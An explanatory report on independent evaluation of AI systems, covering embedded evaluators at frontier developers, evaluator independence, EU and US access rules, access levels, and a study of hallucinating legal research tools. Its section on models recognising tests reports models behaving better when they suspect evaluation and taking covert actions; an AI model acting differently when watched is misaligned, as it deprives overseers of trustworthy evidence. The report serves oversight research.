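In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Evaluators who work inside a developer in this way are called embedded evaluators.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations replied with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

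- Evaluators keep editorial control. Frontier companies don't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company gets limited time to request redactions, and only for reasons such as security, privacy or intellectual property.
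- The company does not retaliate over unflattering results, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off funding.
- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive customer data, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

The letter appeared on the same day as the Accenture announcement. Accenture's existing business with Anthropic seems to break its first condition, though the letter is not legally binding.

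Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that a METR team had started work at Anthropic with employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six researchers use company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood* (Syzov, 2026, in Ukrainian). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

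On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it.

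This case illustrates the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). METR saw a great deal, but readers have to trust its judgement about material they can't inspect, and another expert might have read that material differently. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since competitors would read the report too. A regulator could obtain the full version in confidence and ask a second group of experts to interpret it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving unredacted reports to boards and company executives, and in some cases to regulators.

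OpenAI's offer was narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named four organisations: METR; Transluce; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models. Transluce set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce, 2026). Transluce's staff get six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. They can use a handful of models and read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

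OpenAI approves the participating Transluce staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access under this arrangement is not comparable to an employee's.

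Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They too can explain publicly what limited their work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further restriction, that Apollo can't publish information from employee conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and considers the partners credible, but concludes that the pilots don't meet Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

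Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made a similar criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx said that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees, who can tell evaluators what they have missed, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

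Even generous access for evaluators may change little inside a company. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluation programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. A regulator reviewing such a programme could ask the developer for an example of a decision that an evaluator's finding changed.

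### Protecting evaluators and their contacts

Employees who talk to an evaluator can lose their jobs. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

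The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how, not whether, to communicate with METR, and responded that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public accounts don't settle who is right. A company has to be able to discipline staff who improperly share secrets, even with a trusted evaluator. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, an employee who can't tell in advance which conversations are allowed is safest saying nothing, and the evaluator then loses a source.

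The open letter from September covers only part of this problem. It asks companies to allow candid conversations with staff, but the protection against retaliation it requests is for evaluators. OpenAI's November terms give employees a clearer rule. NPR reports that if someone who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The rule reduces the risk that an employee breaks policy by accident, but it also means a worried employee can't approach Apollo privately.

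A better agreement would state which subjects employees can discuss and give them a confidential way to contact the evaluator. It would also forbid dismissing employees for doing so in good faith, and refer disputes over sensitive information to someone outside the employee's line of management. Evaluators also need protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbours, which would legally protect auditors and safety researchers who work in good faith and follow established good practice. Continued funding after an unwelcome report matters just as much to a small organisation.

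### Personal and intellectual ties

Some critics think evaluators and developers are too close even when neither pays the other. Many people in AI safety know one another, in some cases through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats the risks of advanced AI as one of its main priorities.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The post quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Accountants generally consider it a conflict of interest for an auditor to have lived with or dated someone under audit, and Gyges doubts that METR could meet such a standard. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only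 as long as Anthropic allows. Bank supervisors, to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators, do not need a bank's invitation.

This kind of criticism is guilt by association, according to a commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post by Gabriel Alfour, who co-founded the campaign group Torchbearer Community. The commenter argues that because expertise is rare, people who understand frontier models are likely to have worked together, and that critics should point to specific decisions an evaluator got wrong. The commenter accepts that evaluators' fear of losing access if they speak out is a fairer criticism.

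METR's record gives that reply some support. Its report on Anthropic's research led to public alarm and calls for new regulation, which an evaluator friendly to the company is unlikely to have wanted. But shared beliefs can also lead evaluators to overestimate what a model can do, because someone who already expects AI to be catastrophic may read ambiguous evidence as alarming. Disclosure helps with both problems, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Regulators can also add an evaluator from outside the field, such as a university security group with no history in AI safety.

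### Arrangements that don't depend on an invitation

Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* summarises Alfour's further argument that even a perfectly trustworthy warning matters only if someone has to act on it. Laws could require both the evaluation and a response, and several American proposals try to do at least part of this.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 into law on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary, according to MINT Research. These developers will no longer be able to avoid outside scrutiny by not inviting it, but because they commission the audits, they may be able to pick lenient auditors. Because these are compliance audits, a company could also pass one while its advertising overstates what its model can do.

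The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

The proposed FRONTIER Act would use licensed verification organisations, which certify that a model meets specific claims or requirements. A licence gives an evaluator a reason to do good work, provided that the licensing authority checks the work and is willing to withdraw the licence. Licensing alone would not stop companies from choosing the most lenient licence holder, so it would be useful to add Brundage's rule that companies pay evaluators but do not select them.

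Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by industry. If developers pooled their money, no single developer could punish the body for a bad result by cancelling a contract. But all the developers might still share an interest in easy standards, and the largest contributors could have the most influence. The body would be more credible if people outside the industry appointed its leaders and contributions were compulsory.

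Amodei's proposals give government the largest role. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a law would answer Gyges's objection about revocable authority, at least if the evaluators reported to the government as well as to the company. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. The concern is reasonable because large developers can afford compliance more easily than small ones, but a revenue threshold like the one in Illinois would reduce it.

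Public buyers can act before any of these proposals becomes law. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends writing audit requirements into government purchasing, with stricter requirements for health and defence. A hospital authority could choose the evaluator itself, charge the vendor a fixed fee for the test, and make delivery of the full report a condition of the contract.

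## Getting access to the system

Evaluators' conclusions depend on how much access they have. A hospital with an ordinary subscription to a tool that summarises patient records can count the mistakes in the summaries it receives. But it needs the vendor's records to learn whether the vendor already knew about those mistakes or whether other hospitals see more of them, and the vendor may refuse to share those records.

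### What each level of access can establish

The public product is usually the right thing to test when the claim comes from an advertisement. Testers with an ordinary account get the same version, settings and filters as other customers, and a vendor that doesn't know about the test can't prepare for it. The public product is less useful for finding out the most a model can do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that filters can hide a model's full abilities and that usage limits can keep samples too small. Testers who wait for the release also can't warn anyone about problems before it.

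Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs without seeing the model's internals. Customers have a basic form of it, but a developer can offer evaluators a much more informative one before release. The developer can give them a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, let them switch off the safety filters, and show them the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Evaluators can then tell whether a model is unable to answer a dangerous question or is only refusing to, which matters because users may find a way round a refusal.

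Rare behaviour is still hard to find this way. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who tries 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need roughly 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. A popular model gets far more use than that, so a customer will probably see the answer even if the testers did not.

Grey-box access, which exposes some of the internals, can speed up the search. It can include log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to pick each token of an answer. Adding them up gives the log-probability of the whole answer, so a tester can calculate that an answer has, for example, a 1 in 10,000 chance without waiting for it to appear. The model could put the same information in other words, so the true risk of it revealing that information is somewhat higher. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is further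 training on data that the testers choose and can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed.

With white-box access, evaluators can inspect and change everything the model computes. They can read its activations, the numbers the network produces as it processes an input, and look for signs of information the model leaves out of its answer. Charnock and colleagues report that white-box methods have uncovered harmful behaviour in open-weight models that prompting missed. As of their January 2026 paper, no outside evaluator had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

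Inspecting a model doesn't show how the company tested it or what customers do with it. Company records can show whether a developer ran a test five times and published the best result. Usage data can show what people ask and how often the system fails. For instance, a vendor's logs could show a hospital what share of real records contain scanned handwriting. Logs are less useful for studying misuse that nobody has tried yet.

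Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model, information and time into three access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Working days | When it might suit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box, including the chain of thought and versions with fewer safeguards | Topics in the training data, system prompt, statements about internal results, performance of safeguards | At least 20 | Minor updates and models that pose little systemic risk |
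| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and log-probabilities | Methods of internal evaluations, tool configurations and settings | At least 20 | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

A company can give an evaluator more of one kind of access and less of another, but the extra access doesn't always make up for what's missing. White-box methods may expose a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) that an evaluator with the full training data would miss. An evaluator with only a week can't make much use of a thousand pages of records. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

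Developers can share some useful information while giving up almost nothing. OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The statement revealed no secrets and gave METR some assurance that it hadn't missed something obvious, though METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

The three levels are for tests of dangerous capabilities, and checking most product claims requires much less access. A hospital checking the record summariser would probably learn more from an ordinary user account, the vendor's test reports and a log of known errors than from a view of the model's activations.

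### Models that recognise tests

Some frontier models can tell a test from real use, which gives evaluators a newer reason to ask for deeper access. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with customers, so a good result is weaker evidence.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, names models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that speculated during tests that they were being tested. Evaluators who can read the chain of thought will notice such remarks, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic examined the internals of its Claude Mythos Preview, it found unstated awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness.

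Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. Apollo and OpenAI checked whether it affected OpenAI's o3 by editing the model's reasoning. Removing passages about a possible test raised the rate of covert actions (ones the model conceals) from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators who can only send prompts can't run this experiment, and with only the 13.2% figure they would have underestimated the problem by almost half.

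Ordinary tests are still somewhat useful, because experiments that edit a model's reasoning are artificial and o3 still misbehaved in tests it appeared to recognise. But Apollo argues that evaluators should now assume that a model's awareness of being tested affects every black-box result. It wants them to have access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. Some developers can also suppress a model's internal signs of this awareness so that it treats a test as real use, and Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same.

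Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from the access it recommends, but a developer's own work supports the recommendation. Anthropic suppressed signs of evaluation awareness in two of its models and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. White-box methods are also uncertain, because someone has to show that a tool meant to detect this awareness in a model's activations isn't detecting something else, such as unusual wording.

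The problem is smaller for ordinary product claims. A researcher's legal question can look exactly like a lawyer's, and researchers at Stanford University relied on this when they tested AI tools for legal research.

### Testing the public product: AI for legal research

In 2023, a court in New York sanctioned a lawyer for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The two dominant American legal publishers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (which owns Westlaw), then released AI tools that they said avoided such inventions, or "hallucinations". LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database and gives the documents it finds to a language model, which writes the answer.

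Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) report in *Hallucination-Free?* that neither company had published evidence for its claims. The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so they could not choose questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty questions covered general legal research, including bar exam questions. Another 70 concerned differences between courts or recent changes in the law, 30 were about simple facts of cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

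The team ran the questions in spring 2024 and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for its key points. Another person, who had seen only the written instructions, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them.

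| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | About 20% | 62% | Over 17% |

With 202 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the hallucination rate is roughly 27% to 40% for Westlaw and 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. All three legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working without a legal database. Westlaw's high rate may come partly from its longer answers, which averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI and so had more room for mistakes. Some mistakes were basic. In one answer, Westlaw's tool wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which a state court cannot do.

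### Whether the test matched the claim

In its slogan, LexisNexis promised only that linked citations would lead to real documents, a narrower claim than the one Magesh and colleagues tested. A real document can still be irrelevant. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case by a different judge. Magesh and colleagues observe that under this narrow definition of "hallucination-free", a tool could qualify by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question.

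Thomson Reuters has a similar defence. Magesh and colleagues quote one of its executives as saying that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) prints the rest of the remark, which was mainly about made-up cases and statutes. The 33% error rate does not contradict that claim. But a regulator would need to consider how lawyers would understand the advertising, and many would expect "hallucination-free" to mean more than a working link.

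### The refused access

The first version of the study, published in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's main AI tool. Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access, so the team tested Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on the company's guides and articles about legal practice. Critics called the comparison with Lexis+ AI unfair. LawNext reports that Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker asked the Westlaw tool why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case, a question Ask Practical Law AI had got wrong. The tool correctly replied that she had not dissented.

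Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial* also objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not built for researching cases and statutes. It said the company saw the study a few days before publication and then offered the right tool. Magesh and colleagues say they got access only after the first results came out. Either way, the offer came too late for the first version. Thomson Reuters said it was confident that a follow-up would be positive.

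The team tested the Westlaw tool between 23 and 27 May. It was about twice as accurate as Ask Practical Law AI, which supports the complaint about the first comparison. But it hallucinated nearly twice as often as either of the other tools. The refusal gave the public a misleading picture for a week or two and did not protect the company from a bad result.

An agency should record a refusal like this and say which product it tested instead. It should not treat the refusal as proof of a poor product, since a company may have ordinary reasons for limiting a new tool to paying law firms.

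### The vendors' figures

LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own analysis suggested a much lower hallucination rate (*Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024). It had also released an improved version of Lexis+ AI in late April, after most or all of the testing. Lambert, who had criticised the first version of the study, told the same publication that the vendors had over-promised and could no longer excuse errors by saying the products would improve.

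After the retest, Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests of the Westlaw tool showed about 90% accuracy. Those tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The company suspected that the Stanford questions included types its customers rarely or never asked. It also pointed out that the tool's home page warned users about occasional inaccuracies.

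Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions were deliberately hard and did not represent everyday use. They wanted to know whether vendors had solved the problem, and they note that only the vendors know what customers ask. But unusual questions can't explain the whole gap between 42% and 90%, because the tools were most accurate on false-premise questions, probably the least typical kind, and less accurate on questions closer to lawyers' real work.

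A regulator could settle much of this dispute with usage data. It could take a random sample of questions from the vendor's logs, remove anything that identifies clients, and have independent lawyers grade the answers. That would give an error rate on customers' actual questions, which neither side has published. Thomson Reuters' grading procedure sounds careful, and the company might do well on such a test.

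### Later tests of legal tools

The products have changed since 2024, and later evidence is mixed. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes a test by Vals AI, an evaluation company, that used 210 legal research questions. ChatGPT and three specialist tools were 79% to 81% accurate, compared with 71% for lawyers working without AI. The lawyers did better on about a third of question types, especially those that needed close interpretation.

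That test did not cover Lexis+ AI or Westlaw because LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters chose not to take part. A third large vendor, vLex, agreed and then withdrew before publication, saying that the benchmark was not designed for tools like its. If vendors can withdraw after testing starts, published averages may overstate how well the market as a whole performs. A buyer or regulator can prevent this by testing products whether or not the vendor agrees, where the law and the contract allow it.

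In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Ouyang and Hariri (2026) tested the two large vendors' tools on surveys of the law across American states. Westlaw's tool was 58% accurate and Lexis+ AI 64%, both worse than a standard retrieval system. The researchers, who are also at Stanford, compared the products with STARA, a custom tool for researching statutes, so it would be useful for another group to repeat the test. Surveying many states is also harder than answering a typical question. In the Vals test, accuracy fell by 11 points on questions that covered several states.

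In April 2026 a US appeals court also found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, another Thomson Reuters product, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). One brief isn't enough to estimate an error rate. LLRX also warns against applying the Stanford figures to the versions now on sale, and neither of the later tests repeated the original 202 questions.

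The tests by Magesh and colleagues would be hard to repeat. They kept half of the questions out of their public dataset so that companies could not train on them. But they could test the tools only by typing every question into the vendors' websites, so the vendors may have had all 202 in their logs since 2024.

### Terms of service and safe harbours

A subscription does not let a researcher test a system freely. LexisNexis's terms of service forbid automated access, so the Stanford team pasted each question into a chat window by hand. This was one reason they used only 202 questions. Access to newer products, such as Harvey and vLex's Vincent AI, was even more restricted.

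The terms of service for general-purpose models commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards or produce harmful material, but a safety researcher may have to do both to find out whether the safeguards work. The company can then threaten legal action or close the researcher's account, which may end a project halfway through. Even if it rarely does either, a doctoral student or a small nonprofit may decide not to take the risk.

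*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published by Shayne Longpre and colleagues in March 2024, proposed that companies make two promises to researchers. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Some 350 people signed an open letter in support. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend the researcher's account. Independent reviewers, such as universities, would help decide who qualifies for this protection, and researchers would have a right of appeal.

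Companies have adopted some protections for independent researchers. The broadest are in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories promise not to retaliate against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger public safety, and must follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt.

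The Code's promise appears in its rules for evaluators whom a company has given access, so a researcher with an ordinary account may not be able to rely on it. Companies also reasonably worry that attackers will claim to be researchers. Registering researchers in advance would help, provided that someone other than the company can hear appeals.

A safe harbour protects only people who already have access, so it would not have got the Stanford team into Westlaw's tool in April 2024. The team needed the company's consent, a customer willing to help, or a public body with the power to require access.

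### The EU's powers to demand access

Article 91 of the AI Act allows the European Commission, through its AI Office, to require developers of general-purpose models to hand over the technical documents they must keep under the Act, along with any other information needed to check whether they are complying. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and set a deadline. A developer that supplies incorrect or misleading information risks a fine.

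Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance. The office can also do this to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the independent scientific panel that advises it. The Commission can appoint outside experts for this, and it can demand far more access to the model than a customer gets, through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

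Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike METR or the Stanford team, the AI Office can therefore back a request for access with the threat of a fine.

Both articles cover only general-purpose models and the duties that the Act places on their developers. A consumer authority that doubts an advertisement for a legal research tool can't use them, and neither can a hospital. The quality of an Article 92 evaluation will also depend heavily on the experts the Commission appoints, because a legal right to inspect source code is of little use without people who can interpret it.

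### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

Most access for outside evaluators will probably come through the Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for developers to show they meet the Act's requirements. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have their models with systemic risk tested by independent external evaluators as well as by their own staff. They can skip the external testing if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched in good time and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could become a loophole if companies advertise the work on terms that good evaluators won't accept.

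The Code calls for "appropriate" access without listing what that includes. Charnock and colleagues developed their three levels partly to fill this gap. They match AL1 to what the Code calls "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods, and treat AL1 as the minimum. They base several parts of AL1 on the Code, which says, for instance, that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. For monitoring after release, the Code also requires companies to give external evaluators the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, along with its chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should have this access for the full risk assessment too, since the security risk and the cost are about the same.

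This is one reading of the Code, and the paper acknowledges that others may disagree about which level a situation calls for. It argues that developers can provide AL2 now. Companies have offered several parts of it before, including fine-tuning and log-probabilities.

Apollo Research wants the AI Office to issue guidance on what counts as state-of-the-art access. It proposes that external evaluators get whatever access a company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that the external evaluators don't need it or that an alternative would work as well. This rule would adapt as methods improve. It would also give companies a small incentive to test their own systems less thoroughly, so it would work best alongside a fixed minimum level of access.

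### Executive Order 14409

The United States relies more on cooperation. Under Executive Order 14409, developers can choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days. The order also provides for a classified benchmark and designation by the director of the National Security Agency.

The order allows at most twenty business days, or four weeks, which is close to the normal minimum under the European Code. A developer can also decline without being fined.

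A government can arrange voluntary access quickly, and developers may share more with testers they trust than they would in reply to a formal demand from an agency that might fine them. The UK and US institutes have already received some grey-box access this way. OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes details of how their safeguards worked and the scores that their safety filters produced, which helped the testers find weaknesses.

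Keeping a benchmark classified prevents developers from training a model on its questions, and it keeps a test of hacking skills from becoming a guide for hackers. But outside scientists can't check whether the benchmark measures what officials think it does, and there is already a dispute over secret tests. The NSA's role also suggests a focus on national security, so an agency that wants to know whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice will probably have to get its evidence elsewhere.

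A government can also require outside scrutiny without doing the testing itself, as Illinois will with the annual audits in SB 315. Evaluators hosted by companies may get more access than any of these routes would give them, but only for as long as the company agrees.

### Trade secrets, security and cost

Developers' objections to deeper access have some merit. Researchers have used log-probabilities, which look harmless, to work out part of the internal structure of a commercial model. Activations and gradients (which show how small changes inside a model would alter its output) could reveal more. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

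Leaks could help attackers as well as competitors. An evaluator may hold a version of the model that refuses nothing, along with a list of prompts that get past the public version's filters. The theft of METR's access key earlier in 2026 involved only public models, but it showed that evaluators are targets.

Charnock and colleagues answer these concerns with safeguards, many of them already routine in other industries:

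- Evaluators work through a controlled interface or at the company's offices, so that the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) never leave its servers.
- Each person sees only what the task requires, through an account that expires automatically.
- The company logs which files evaluators open and what they run.
- Staff escort visitors, and the most sensitive documents stay in a reading room.
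- Non-disclosure agreements protect trade secrets.

These measures would stop most accidental leaks and make deliberate theft easier to trace, but they can also hinder the evaluators. If the company logs every query, it learns what the evaluators suspect and can prepare its answer. A broad non-disclosure agreement can keep embarrassing results out of the public report along with trade secrets. A regulator could require the company to send the logs to a security team separate from the people whose work is under review, and bar any agreement that restricts what evaluators tell the regulator.

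Engineers are also developing tools that would let evaluators run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. One type, the secure enclave, is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them for the largest models. For now, enclaves also need everyone involved to be online at the same time.

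The demands on staff time and the release schedule are harder to deal with. Someone at the company has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, and the staff who could do this well are often busy preparing the release. A month of testing can delay a launch. If the company keeps improving the model in the meantime, evaluators may finish their report on a version that nobody will use. Shared standards would save companies and evaluators some of the time they spend negotiating terms, and a single contact person at the company would save more. Evaluators could also start on an early version and repeat only the most important tests on the final one.

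The burden of access should be proportionate to the risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for a minor update and reserve AL3 mainly for cases such as a large jump in capability or a release decision that depends on the result. For most commercial claims, an agency can begin by testing the public product, then ask for test reports and a sample of usage data if the results differ from the advertising. If the vendor then says the sample was unfair, as Thomson Reuters did, the agency can reasonably ask for a better one.

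## Testing what a system can do

Suppose a hospital has an account for release 3.2 of the record summariser, 40 patient records that the vendor has never seen, and two doctors willing to grade the summaries. The vendor claims that 95% of summaries contain no error or omission that could change a patient's treatment. The hospital can check this claim in a few weeks, but mistakes in the test could make the product look better or worse than it is.

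Some of the most practical advice on avoiding those mistakes comes from OpenAI, whose own models are under test. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that outside evaluators work hard to get the best performance out of a model. That suits OpenAI when the results reach customers, but less so when the test is for a dangerous ability.

### Fixing the version and the purpose

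Testers should first note the exact release, its settings and the date. A vendor that runs its product online can change the model overnight, and if this happens during testing, the later results will describe a different system. The usual sign is a sudden shift in scores partway through. Testers can check for a shift by running the same few records on the first and last days and comparing the scores.

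They also need to decide what the result is for. OpenAI distinguishes between finding the most a system can do, comparing systems under the same conditions, and testing safeguards against attack. To find a system's limit, testers give it the tools that suit it best. For a comparison, they use the same tasks, scoring and budget for every system. A common error is to run a comparison and then describe the score as the system's limit. The hospital only wants to know how the product performs as delivered, so it should keep the vendor's default settings.

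### Unseen tasks

Contamination is most likely with public benchmarks, because anyone training a model on text from the internet may collect the questions and answers. A model with a search tool can also find the answers during the test. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. Testers can also compare results on old and new tasks. If a model solves 90% of the published problems but only 60% of new ones that people find equally hard, it has probably memorised some of the published answers. Private records are safer, but a hospital that has been trying out the product may already have sent the vendor the records it plans to use for testing.

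New tasks often contain mistakes. The answer key may be wrong, a file may be missing, or the scoring may require something that isn't in the instructions. These faults lower scores, but others raise them. For example, a programming task may include the project's history, which contains the fix. Testers should suspect a task that every system fails, or one that a system passes implausibly fast. The best precaution is to have an expert attempt each task first.

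Faulty tasks matter most when scores are high. *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Import AI, a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, treats a score of 93.9% on the software-repair test SWE-bench as effectively the maximum. It notes that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet, a set of pictures for testing image recognition, are wrong or ambiguous. A program that recognised every picture correctly might therefore score only about 94%, and one that scored 99% might have learned the mistakes.

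Near this ceiling, a small difference in score is weak evidence of which system is better, and testers need harder tasks. METR had this problem with its "time horizon", which measures a model by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that METR put one Claude model at 16 hours or more, near the most METR could measure without new tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR's own November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

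### Tools, budget and effort

Many models now work through long tasks inside a harness, the software that gives a model its tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it retry after an error. Whether a model finishes a task can depend on the harness. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long tasks when the harness condensed earlier work so that the relevant parts remained available to the model.

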